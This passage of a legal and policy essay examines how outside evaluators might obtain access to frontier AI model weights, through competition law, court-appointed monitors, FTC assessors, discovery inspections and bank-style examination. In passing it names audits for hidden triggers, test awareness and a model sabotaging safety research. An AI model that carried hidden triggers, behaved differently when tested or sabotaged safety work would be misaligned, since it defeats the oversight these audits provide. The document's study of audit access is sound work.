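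It could try to avoid this problem by defining the market as access to one model. Nobody can evaluate GPT-6 by studying the weights of Llama, so each developer has a monopoly over access to its own models. But by this reasoning nearly every company has a monopoly over its own products, so a judge would want a reason to treat a single model as its own market.

The evaluator must also show that the refusal harms competition in a second market. A small market for evaluation exists, but some of the leading evaluators, including METR, do not charge the developers they assess. The requirement is easier to meet under EU law, because authorities do not have to define the second market precisely.

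It is harder to show that the developer competes in that market. Developers test their own models and publish the results, but that is different from being in the business of evaluating models for others. The evaluator could reply that the developer might enter the market later. In *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, Castillo de la Torre (2025), a Commission lawyer giving his personal views, notes that the Italian authority relied on the fact that Google had developed, or could develop, an app with features like Enel's. A frontier developer could certainly sell evaluations. But the Italian authority had stronger evidence, because Google Maps already helped drivers find charging stations and competed with Enel's app for users and their data.

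Whether the weights are indispensable depends on what the evaluator sells. Many audit questions can be answered by querying the model, so an evaluator that sells general safety reports would fail the *Bronner* test, and probably the second element of *MCI*. An evaluator that sells tests for hidden triggers or test awareness has a much better argument, because it needs the model's internals and cannot build a substitute. The developer would answer that the evaluator had defined its product so narrowly that only access to the weights would suffice.

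In the EU, the evaluator would try to avoid this element by relying on *Android Auto*. The developer built its API for other companies, lets customers build products on the model, and has perhaps let a few outsiders study the model's internals. The developer would reply that it opened the API but kept the weights closed. Google lost a similar argument because other apps were already on Android Auto itself. The developer's argument is stronger if no outsider has ever worked on its weights, but it weakens with each outsider the developer admits.

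The refusal must also harm competition. Under *Bronner* the evaluator would have to show that it could no longer compete, while under *Android Auto* it is enough that the refusal could hinder competition. A developer with no evaluation business does not win customers by shutting an evaluator out. It may want to protect trade secrets, avoid embarrassment or save staff time, and though some of these motives are bad for the public, they are not attempts to take over the evaluation market.

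Security is the developer's most natural defence, and both US and EU law accept it in principle. In the US, the evaluator must show that access is feasible. In the EU, the developer must first give evidence of the risk, and the authority must then rebut that evidence. RAND's SL4 benchmark would be strong evidence against handing over a copy of the weights, but less convincing against hosted access under the restrictions that apply to staff. An internal email about bad publicity could weaken the defence, as the document about policy weakened Google's.

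Even if the evaluator overcomes all these problems, it faces another under *Trinko*, because the developer does not sell hosted weight access. The developer would have to build an interface, vet the evaluator and supervise the work, much as Verizon had to build new systems for its rivals.

An evaluator that had lost its access might look more like the plaintiff in *Aspen Skiing*. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could point to a voluntary arrangement that had worked. But in *Aspen Skiing* the Court inferred a bad motive because the defendant gave up income. METR does not pay for its access, so Anthropic would save money by ending it.

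A ruling in METR's favour could also backfire. Witnesses at hearings for the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, a report the department withdrew in May 2009, warned that companies may never start dealing if they cannot safely stop. A developer that feared a permanent duty to admit evaluators might never admit any.

### Why a business customer has a better claim

The doctrine is a much better fit for a company that builds a product on a developer's model. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, five days' notice that it would lose direct access to several Claude models. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) uses the case to argue for new rules, and notes that Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritizing lasting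 partnerships because its capacity was limited. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

| Issue | Evaluator refused hosted weight access | Coding company cut off from the API |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer compete with the claimant? | Rarely | Yes, through its own coding tool |
| Does it already sell what the claimant wants? | No | Yes, at standard prices |
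| Did it build the service for others to use? | Doubtful for the weights | Yes |
| Can the claimant manage without it? | For many audit questions | Perhaps, by using other models |
| Could the refusal help the developer's own business? | Usually not | Yes, if users move to its tool |
| Is security a good reason to refuse? | Possibly | Usually not, for ordinary use |
| Could a court set the terms? | With difficulty | Yes, by copying other customers' terms |

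Windsurf might still have lost. It would have had to prove that Anthropic was dominant, even though it offered its own users more than 20 models, including several from Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic could also have said that it did not want to supply its main rival. But a court could have compared how Anthropic treated Windsurf with how it treated other customers, and been sceptical of its claim about capacity, which resembled Otter Tail's claim that it needed its lines for its own customers.

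Competition law could help an auditor when a developer withholds something it already sells, for example by closing a critical researcher's paid API account while still serving everyone else on the same terms. The researcher would still have to prove dominance and harm to competition, but a court could easily enforce an order to restore the account, which would protect only black-box access.

### Proposals to treat models as essential facilities

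Legal scholars have applied these ideas to foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. They mostly want to protect those companies. Zapata Sevilla expects the most capable models to become platforms on which other firms depend, and thinks Article 102 already covers a refusal to let competitors use them. But he wants authorities to intervene rarely, because developers will invest less if they must share their successes but bear the cost of their failures alone. Even large technology companies make investments that fail, as Microsoft did with Windows Phone.

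Zapata Sevilla suggests that authorities relax the indispensability requirement and focus on the developer's reasons for refusing. They would find an abuse only if objective evidence left no explanation except a wish to exclude competitors. An evaluator would find this standard almost impossible to meet, since a developer can nearly always point to real secrets and security risks. He discusses access for safety checks separately, as a matter for regulators, and bases it on the public order and public morals exceptions in international treaties. He does not suggest that private auditors could use competition law to gain access.

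Ramzanali and Rajan want stronger duties. Their proposed neutrality rule would bar a developer from unreasonably discriminating between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, access or quality of service. They model the rule on the duties of telephone companies. They prefer a new statute to antitrust lawsuits, which they consider slow and limited to one developer at a time. They list others who have discussed or called for similar policies, including Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, and Fei-Fei Li.

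The draft statute would not give an auditor the weights, because a developer that offered white-box access to no customers would be treating them all alike. It would also let developers protect themselves against malicious activity and security incidents. But it could help independent researchers keep their ordinary API accounts without having to prove that the developer was dominant. It could also stop a developer from giving them slower service or fewer model versions than comparable customers.

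Neutrality rules help when a company gives one customer something it denies another. Developers typically give almost nobody outside the company deep access, so requiring equal treatment would not get auditors that access.

### Evaluation as a market that developers close off

An evaluator's lawyer could answer many of these points by comparing evaluation to repair. Kodak sold copiers and serviced them, competing with independent repair firms. When Kodak restricted the supply of spare parts, the firms sued, and in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992) the Supreme Court let their claim go to a jury. Kodak faced competition in selling copiers, but it could still have power over parts for its own machines, because customers who already owned one could not switch cheaply. The jury later found against Kodak. In this analogy, the weights are the spare parts, evaluation is the repair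 service, and the developer's own safety report competes with the independent one.

The comparison with Kodak answers the objection that a developer faces strong competition from other models. It is also a good reason to treat evaluation as a separate activity that a developer can suppress. But Kodak had sold parts to the repair firms and made money from servicing its machines, whereas developers do not sell access to their weights or charge for their safety reports. Many of their customers can also switch models more easily than an office could replace its copiers.

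Intellectual property is another obstacle. After the Supreme Court's ruling, one federal appeals court held that wanting to keep others from using a patented product is presumed to be a valid reason to refuse to deal, unless the plaintiff shows that it is a pretext. Another held that antitrust law almost never limits a patent owner's right to refuse. A developer would try to extend this reasoning to the copyrights or trade secrets it claims in its weights.

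A bolder argument is that the refusal protects the developer's position in the market for models. If customers cannot compare how safe models are, they cannot reward a safer competitor. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) offer some support, since they count a product's security and privacy protection as part of its quality and treat worse quality as a possible harm to consumers. The economic point is sound, but the legal argument would be new, because the firms seeking access in the cases described above were actual or potential competitors of the company that refused, not inspectors acting on behalf of a product's buyers.

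The claim would be much stronger on different facts. Suppose a developer sells safety certificates to banks that use its model, and the banks insist on tests that nobody can run just by querying the model. The developer's certification unit tests the weights through a hosted interface, and the developer sells the same access to two partner firms at a fixed price. A third firm has the same security clearance and offers that price, but the developer turns it away, stating in an internal message that the firm's cheaper certificates would take business from the developer's own unit.

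If the developer is also dominant, this claim meets nearly every condition. The developer competes with the firm it rejected, already sells the access, has shown that it can provide that access safely and has revealed an anticompetitive motive. A court could order it to offer the rejected firm the same terms as the other two. In the EU, the rejected firm could also try to avoid the strict indispensability test by arguing that the developer had built the interface for others to use.

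Some of these facts could arise without anyone planning them. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire. If it had done so and kept selling Goodfire's services to others, it would have competed with independent evaluators and might have gained from excluding them. Demand from insurers or large customers for independent white-box reports would help prove that a market exists.

A qualified auditor would also have a stronger claim if several developers agreed on a list of approved auditors and excluded it. The case would then resemble *Terminal Railroad*. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court said that joint action raises greater concerns than a single firm's refusal and has a simpler remedy, admitting the outsider on equal terms. The auditor would still have to show that the agreement harmed competition, and the developers could defend reasonable standards of competence and security.

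Even a successful claim might not produce a good audit. The court or authority would have to decide which checkpoints the evaluator could study, for how long, with which tools and under what limits on output. The *Trinko* court warned judges against imposing duties that require this kind of daily supervision, although judges have appointed technical committees to help enforce some antitrust judgments. One witness at the Justice Department's hearings recalled that General Motors and the Federal Trade Commission had argued for 19 years over what terms were reasonable. An order designed to restore competition might also not cover training records, staff interviews or the right to publish.

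The evaluator would probably also win too late. Italy's competition authority opened its case against Google in May 2019, and the final Italian judgment came more than six years later. A frontier model may be out of use long before a case like that ends. The Commission can order temporary measures in urgent cases. But it needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition, so a risk that the model is dangerous would not be enough.

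## Technical monitors and code inspection ordered by courts

American courts already let outside experts study code that companies show to almost nobody. The experts don't have to represent a competitor, although a plaintiff who relies on the duty to share usually does. But a court needs a legal reason to order this access, typically that the company has broken the law, has settled a case that accused it of doing so, or is in a lawsuit where the code is evidence.

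### The Microsoft and Google committees

In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. Microsoft then settled with the Justice Department and nine states. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) required Microsoft to share technical information with other software companies, and a three-person Technical Committee checked that it did.

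Judge Amit Mehta used the same model for Google. He found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, and he chose the remedies in September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), issued that December, requires Google to share search data with approved competitors and license search results to them. A five-person committee monitors Google's compliance.

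| | Microsoft, 2002 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | The plaintiffs and Microsoft choose one each, and those two choose a third | The Justice Department, a group of states and Google choose one each, and those three choose two more |
| Who pays | Microsoft | Google |
| Ban on working for the company or its rivals | One year before and two years after | Six months before and one year after |
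| Code the members may see | Source code | Source code and algorithms |
| Where they work | A permanent office on Microsoft's campus | No fixed office, but reasonable access to Google's premises |
| Whom they may tell | Microsoft, the plaintiffs and the court | Google, the plaintiffs and the court |
| Findings as evidence | Not allowed in enforcement proceedings | Allowed when plaintiffs enforce the judgment |
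| Length of service | 30 months, renewable | 36 months for the first three members and 30 for the others, renewable |
| Length of the judgment | Five years, later extended to 2011 | Six years |

The court appoints the committee's members, and Google can object to the other side's choices only if they lack the required expertise or have a conflict of interest. OpenAI has much more control over Transluce's team, because it approves each member. Google pays the committee's bills, but it can't easily use payment as leverage. To challenge an expense, Google must put the disputed money in escrow and prove that the charge is unreasonable. If it fails to pay promptly, the court can impose sanctions.

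On paper, the members also have broader powers than OpenAI gave its assessors. They can interview any Google employee, copy any document and get reasonable access to any system employees use. They can "study, interrogate, and interact with" the source code and algorithms, which suggests they can run the code as well as read it.

In return, the members accept much stricter secrecy. They may not make any public statement about the committee's activities, so the public will learn of a problem only if the plaintiffs or the court reveal it. METR, by contrast, could publish its criticism of Anthropic's risk report, though not all the evidence behind it.

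The Google judgment does not mention model weights, but the committee could argue that weights are part of Google's "algorithms", or that the servers holding them are systems that employees use. The judgment also covers Google's AI products. For example, Google may not require phone companies to install its Gemini app if they want its app store. However, the committee's members have access to code so that they can carry out their duties under the judgment. They might reasonably inspect a model that helps run advertising auctions, because Google must report changes to those auctions, but they would have no reason to test whether Gemini can help someone make a weapon.

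Mehta also ordered Google to give competitors the user data behind RankEmbed, a model that helps rank search results, but exempted "post-trained LLMs" from disclosure. The exemption shows that a court may treat trained models cautiously. It applies to what competitors receive and does not limit what the committee may see.

### Delays and appeals

Mehta approved the Google committee's first three members on 21 January 2026, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026), but they could not begin work until the end of March. In the meantime, the members, Google and the plaintiffs negotiated terms of service, confidentiality and protection against legal claims.

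The agreement on access to source code and algorithms took longer still. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) states that Google sent its first draft on 14 April and nobody had signed a final version by 4 May, five months after the judgment. The members had also asked in early April to interview a Google employee about security, but a month later Google had not told them whom they could speak to. According to Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, Google reportedly haggled over the members' pay and suggested making the roles part-time.

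Mehta had expected setting up the committee to take a year. That is tolerable under a six-year judgment but would be too slow for an audit of a frontier model. A court could avoid some of this delay by attaching the confidentiality terms to its order instead of leaving the parties to negotiate them afterwards.

Google also wanted automatic access to everything other companies told the committee while it prepared a recommendation. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May, Mehta limited this access to information the committee had relied on for important parts of the recommendation, because he worried that companies would otherwise be less candid. A monitor at an AI developer would need at least as much protection for its sources, particularly employees who report their own managers.

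The ban on working for rivals could make it hard to recruit experts in frontier models, because it would rule out most of their likely private employers for a year after they leave. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* of 14 August 2026, both sides proposed a list of companies that members and staff could not join during that year unless the court made an exception. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek.

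The arrangement depends on appeals by both sides, and the committee will lose its legal basis if Google wins completely. In May Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing and licensing duties during the appeals because they were still months from taking effect, as MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports. Google had not asked him to stop the committee's work. The government's appeal seeks tougher remedies, including an end to the advertising revenue that Google shares with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In early October Google was urging the appeals court to overturn the finding that it broke the law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's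 *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### Assessors under Federal Trade Commission orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can obtain outside checks without a trial. It often settles privacy or data security cases with an order that the company accepts. Many of these orders require the company to hire an independent assessor to review its privacy or security programme every two years, usually for 20 years. A company that violates the order can face large civil penalties.

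Facebook accepted such an order after the FTC accused it of misleading users about their privacy. Under the final version, issued in 2012, Facebook paid for its own assessor and chose the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval. PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Facebook had learned during those two years that a researcher had passed data on millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

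The privacy lawyer Megan Gray argued in 2018 that these assessments were much weaker than the word "audit" implied. An assessor could rely on statements by the company's managers and check the company against goals the managers had helped define. The public saw only redacted versions of the reports. Facebook also had an incentive to choose an assessor that would not cause trouble.

The FTC addressed some of these weaknesses in a 2019 settlement with Facebook, which also included a $5 billion penalty. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely mainly on what managers say. The FTC can remove the assessor, and Facebook may not mislead them, but Facebook still pays for their work.

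If an AI developer lied about its safety testing, the FTC could seek a similar order. The assessor might then need hosted weight access to check whether the developer's new claims were true. The FTC has already issued orders that affect trained models. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. However, deleting a model does not let an outsider examine it. The FTC would also have no grounds for an order against a developer that had made no misleading claims and treated consumers fairly.

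### Inspection during a lawsuit

A private plaintiff can get access to code before anyone has proved a violation. During discovery, when the parties to a US lawsuit exchange evidence, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one side "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other's documents and electronic data. The evidence must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the burden of producing it must be proportionate to the needs of the case. If a company disobeys a discovery order, the judge can fine it, treat disputed facts as proved or decide the case against it.

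Judges protect secrets with protective orders, which limit who can see confidential material and what they can do with it. The federal court in Northern California publishes a model order for cases involving highly sensitive information. Under that order, the company puts its source code on a secured computer that sits in a locked room and has no connection to the internet or other computers. The other side's experts can read the code there but cannot copy it to their own devices. They can request printouts of short passages they need for court papers or expert reports, but not to read the code elsewhere. Judges often add page limits and rules about notes.

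An expert under this model order may not be a current or former employee of the company or its competitors. The company also receives the expert's work history and has time to object. These rules would exclude many people with experience of frontier models. Approved experts can use what they learn only for the lawsuit and must return or destroy the material when the case ends.

Litigation experts can find safety problems under these conditions. After drivers complained that their Toyota cars accelerated without warning, the software expert Michael Barr and his colleagues spent about 18 months studying Toyota's engine-control code in a guarded room. In 2013 Barr told an Oklahoma jury that faults in the code could cause unintended acceleration, and the jury found against Toyota. But his detailed report stayed confidential, so other engineers could not check his analysis or look for the same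 faults in other cars.

### The inspection of OpenAI's training data

These rules have been applied to a frontier AI developer in copyright lawsuits. Authors including the comedian Sarah Silverman sued OpenAI in California in 2023, claiming that it had trained its models on their books without permission. In September 2024 the two sides agreed on how the authors' lawyers and experts would inspect the training data.

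The inspectors had to visit OpenAI's San Francisco office, show identification, sign a confidentiality agreement and leave their phones and cameras outside. They searched the data on a secured computer without internet access. They could take notes but could not copy training data into them.

*The New York Times* and other newspapers made similar claims in New York. OpenAI gave them two virtual machines to search its training data. The newspapers' team had spent more than 150 hours on the search when OpenAI engineers erased its work from one machine in November 2024. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the original file names and folders. The newspapers said they could not use the recovered data to trace their articles and had to repeat much of the work. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the work deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a change the newspapers had requested.

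The same accident could happen to an auditor with hosted weight access, because the developer would control the machines storing the auditor's results. A court that ordered such access should require regular backups and bar the developer from changing the auditor's workspace without written consent.

The *Times* also wanted to test the models. The two sides called this "model inspection", but they were mainly arguing about how many queries the *Times* could run. OpenAI proposed a cap of $15,000 worth of API use, while the *Times* estimated that it needed about $800,000 worth.

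A plaintiff could use this difference in effort to argue for deeper access. Suppose a model has memorized a 50-token passage and, given the words so far, assigns each correct next token a probability of 0.9. It will reproduce the entire passage with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An expert who can only read the model's answers would need almost 200 attempts, on average, to see the passage once. An expert with grey-box access, who can see token probabilities, could calculate the 0.5% from a single run and get a more precise answer than repeated queries would give.

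Later in the New York litigation, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, despite its objections about users' privacy. Judges are therefore willing to order very large disclosures of relevant material. But no publicly known order appears to have given the other side's experts access to the weights of a closed frontier model.

### What a court could order for weights

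Rule 34 does not exclude weights, which are electronic data, and it covers testing as well as copying. If a plaintiff showed that queries and token probabilities could not settle a disputed fact, a judge could order hosted access to the weights on an isolated machine, with an agreed list of tests and a limit on what the experts could take away. A judge would be much less likely to order the developer to hand over a copy, because hosted access would normally provide the same evidence with less risk of theft. The judge could also appoint a neutral expert to run the tests, so that neither side's experts had access to the weights.

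The tests would have to be relevant to the dispute. In a copyright case, experts could look for memorized books but not for hidden triggers. A lawsuit about harm to a user could come closer to a safety audit. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In a case like theirs, an expert could reasonably ask to examine how training had affected the model's responses to users in distress. But the expert could not use the lawsuit to investigate whether the model sabotages safety research or can help someone attack a power grid.

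The parties also decide how long the inspection lasts, since they can settle at any time. A settlement usually ends discovery and leaves the evidence confidential. The model that harmed someone may be out of use by then, and the developer need not let the experts examine its replacement. An outside evaluator that suspects a danger but has no legal claim cannot start this process.

A monitor appointed after a judgment could stay for years and examine new models, and the judge could expressly give the monitor access to weights. But the monitor's job would be to check whether the developer obeyed that judgment. Judge Mehta could give his committee access to Google's algorithms because Google had violated antitrust law. Before a judge could appoint a similar monitor for AI safety, the developer would have to violate a legal duty concerning safety.

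## How bank examiners get access and what it has achieved

Anthropic has compared METR's team to bank examiners. US law lets examiners study all of a bank's business even if no one suspects a problem, whereas a judge needs a lawsuit or a broken law before ordering an inspection. But access has not guaranteed results. Examiners reported serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank 16 months before it collapsed in 2023, but took no enforcement action over them before the collapse.

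### From entry to penalties

Three federal agencies examine US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share federal supervision of state-chartered ones. The Federal Reserve also supervises the companies that own banks.

Under the U.S. Code, the OCC's examiners can make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary, and can put people under oath. The law, as published by the Federal Reserve, extends the same power to a bank's affiliates and their staff, so a bank cannot avoid questions by moving a business into a sister company.

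A bank can hardly refuse to show an examiner its books, because refusal is a legal ground for receivership, in which the government takes control of the bank and sells it or winds it up. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. The law also makes cooperation safer, because a bank that shows its lawyers' advice to a regulator can still keep that advice from people who sue it.

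Banks receive a full on-site examination at least once every 12 months by default, according to Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021). Some smaller banks qualify for an 18-month cycle, and a September 2026 rule may add nearly 200 more, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*.

The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each of the largest US banking firms, those with at least $100 billion in assets. The team supervises the firm year-round, meeting managers regularly and reading internal risk reports. Supervisors also run "horizontal" examinations, in which they ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers.

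If examiners find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", which the bank has to fix, or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the problem is urgent. These findings carry no fine, but a bank that ignores them may face an enforcement action, which is normally public and usually includes a fine, as Banking Dive explains.

Regulators often start with an informal agreement called a memorandum of understanding. For unsafe or unsound practices, they can order a bank to stop, impose daily penalties or end its deposit insurance, as the agencies' new rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets out. Few ordinary banks could keep their customers without that insurance. A national bank convicted of money laundering can also lose its charter, which is its licence to operate.

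### Findings that even the bank may not publish

Examination reports, ratings and letters about findings are confidential supervisory information. They belong to the regulator, and a bank generally needs the regulator's permission to disclose them. In 2026 the FDIC and OCC proposed letting banks share some of this material without asking first, according to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026).

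Regulators have two main reasons for this secrecy. Managers may speak more openly if their words will not be published, and news of a bad rating could start a run on a bank that would otherwise have recovered. AI developers have no depositors, so only the first reason applies to them, but an AI regulator would also have to keep unfixed security holes secret.

Secrecy also keeps examiners' findings from people who could put pressure on a bank. Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders and customers could not see the long list of unresolved findings against it. The public read them only because the Federal Reserve made an exception after the collapse, as the *Preface* (2023) to its review explains.

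The law lets the Comptroller penalize a national bank by publishing its examination report. The Comptroller can do this, after giving 90 days' notice, if the bank has not acted satisfactorily on recommendations within 120 days of receiving them. An AI law could copy this rule, giving a developer time to fix a fault in private but allowing publication if it did not.

### Private experts under section 166

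Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, British regulators can also require a report on a financial firm by an outside "skilled person", usually from an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator sets the questions and either approves the financial firm's choice of expert or, since 2013, hires one itself. The financial firm pays in both cases. Its suppliers and advisers must help the expert, and a court can order them to.

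After the 2008 financial crisis, the main regulator ordered more than 100 of these reports in some years. Its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has usually ordered several dozen a year. A narrow report may cost tens of thousands of pounds, and a large one can cost millions.

This arrangement would suit frontier AI well. A regulator with few interpretability researchers could order a developer to give a specialist laboratory hosted access to its weights and to pay for the laboratory's work. The duty on suppliers would also matter, because a cloud company may run the machines that hold the weights.

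But the expert works for the regulator, and the public may see little of the result. In 2014 the FCA ordered a section 166 review of how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The consulting firm Promontory finished its report in September 2016, and the FCA published only a summary the following year. A parliamentary committee published the full report in February 2018. Many of the firms that write such reports also sell other services to banks, so they have a reason not to upset future clients.

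### Legal protection for company auditors

Company auditors are private firms too, but they don't need a regulator to send them in. UK law gives them access to a company's books at all times and lets them demand explanations from its staff. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads them commits a crime. In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, forbids directors and officers to mislead or coerce an auditor to distort the accounts.

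Listed companies also need an auditor to sign their accounts. If a company withholds important records, the auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion, and the company may then be unable to file acceptable accounts and stay listed. Lawmakers could put the same pressure on an AI developer by allowing it to release a model only with an independent auditor's opinion. The developer would then have a strong reason to grant access, so the auditor would not need a general right of entry.

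Sarbanes-Oxley also gave auditors a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and other firms that audit listed companies at least every three years. Auditors are barred from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and they are hired by a committee of independent directors rather than by the managers whose figures they check.

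These rules have not made audits reliable. In 2023 the board found significant deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it inspected, although it deliberately picks many of the riskier ones. KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank's accounts a clean opinion two weeks before the bank failed. An opinion on past accounts is not a guarantee that a bank will survive, and a certificate for an AI model could similarly mislead people who took it as a guarantee of safety.

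A law that makes it illegal to mislead evaluators would still be worth copying. AI evaluators depend heavily on what a developer's staff tell them, and such a law would burden an honest developer very little.

### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took large deposits from technology companies, mostly above the insured limit, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose, the bonds lost value. Depositors panicked in March 2023, and the bank failed within days.

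The bank then had 31 open findings, three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve (2023). Supervisors had issued 54 findings since 2019. They were slow to move from finding faults to forcing repairs, as the dates in the Federal Reserve's review show.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | The bank's parent company passes $100 billion in assets and moves to stricter supervision |
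| May 2021 | Supervisors rate the bank satisfactory overall and strong on liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals |
| November 2021 | A new team issues six findings on liquidity, but colleagues decide there is too little support for a worse governance rating |
| May 2022 | Supervisors issue three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | They rate governance deficient and begin planning a memorandum of understanding |
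| November 2022 | They issue a finding on the bank's models of interest rate risk |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails, with the memorandum still in draft |

The memorandum had been in preparation for nearly seven months. Several agencies and departments had to agree on it, and some wanted to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it. In 2021, supervisors had told the bank to expect another memorandum, about its computer systems, but they dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

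Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. They were also short-staffed. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3%. The new team supervising the bank was approved for 20 people but had only 15 in December 2022.

Others put more blame on what supervisors chose to examine. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had been "plenty assertive" about the wrong risks. The open findings give this view some support, since only seven of the 31 dealt directly with liquidity or interest rates, and about half concerned computer systems, data and suppliers. Supervisors kept rating the bank's handling of market risk as satisfactory until it failed.

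Both explanations are probably right. Supervisors underestimated the interest-rate risk, and they identified the liquidity problems early but let them continue. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make supervisors consider both future risks and relevant financial indicators.

The Federal Reserve wrote the review of its own work in under seven weeks, with the benefit of hindsight. It has since begun another, described in its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*. Three senators worry that the new review will shift blame away from the loosening of bank rules, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership* (2026).

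The four causes in the 2023 review did not include a lack of access. An AI regulator could have every record it wanted and still fail in the same way, especially since a developer may release several models in the time Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent on one memorandum. US law already requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital stayed above them. Deadlines would help, so an AI law could instead set a date by which a developer must fix an urgent fault or stop using the model.

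### Deference at the New York Fed

Examiners may also hold back because they don't want to upset the bank. Carmen Segarra joined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in October 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding, and she refused. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012 and denied that the finding was the reason. A court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was true.

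Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and the news organization ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In one, a senior supervisor called a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". Examiners questioned Goldman only mildly about the deal. Afterwards one of them suggested telling Goldman not to take their interest as criticism, so that it would keep disclosing such deals.

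Those examiners worried about losing the bank's goodwill even though they could legally demand the information. An evaluator whose access depends entirely on a developer's consent has much more reason to worry.

The recordings are one examiner's selection from a single posting, but they fit other evidence. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, studied the New York Fed at its president's request and found that staff deferred to banks and were afraid to speak up. In *Banker's Thumb*, the historians Conti-Brown and Vanatta write that examiners were seen after the 2008 crisis as having helped banks take risks, if they had played any part in the crisis at all.

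People also move between bank examiners and banks. In 2014 Goldman fired a banker, himself a former New York Fed examiner, who had obtained confidential supervisory documents through a former colleague. Goldman later paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. AI evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of specialists, so compulsory access would not remove the concerns about METR's closeness to Anthropic and would still need strict rules on changing jobs.

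### What changed in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have since made it harder for examiners to act on what they find. In autumn 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on serious threats to a bank's safety and give less priority to procedures and paperwork, according to its *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026). Rugaber and Sweet (2025) reported that industry groups praised the change and the previous head of supervision criticized it.

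The Federal Reserve also told examiners to rely on a bank's own auditors, if they are good enough, to decide whether the bank has fixed a problem. It stopped doing horizontal reviews of large banks except when its leaders consider one critically necessary, according to the Miami Herald's *How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision*. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve started reviewing old findings and planned to drop those that did not fit the new approach, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Fed Moves to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* (2026).

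The OCC and FDIC went further with a binding rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that examiners can now require a bank to address a problem only if the bank has broken a banking law or departed from prudent standards. The departure must be one that has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or could cause a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. For other weaknesses, examiners can offer "supervisory observations", which the bank is free to ignore.

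Opponents argued that poor procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience, and cited Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks. The bank's record supports the agencies on interest rates, but much less on governance. Supervisors rated its governance deficient seven months before it failed. An examiner who must first show likely financial harm may take longer to require corrections.

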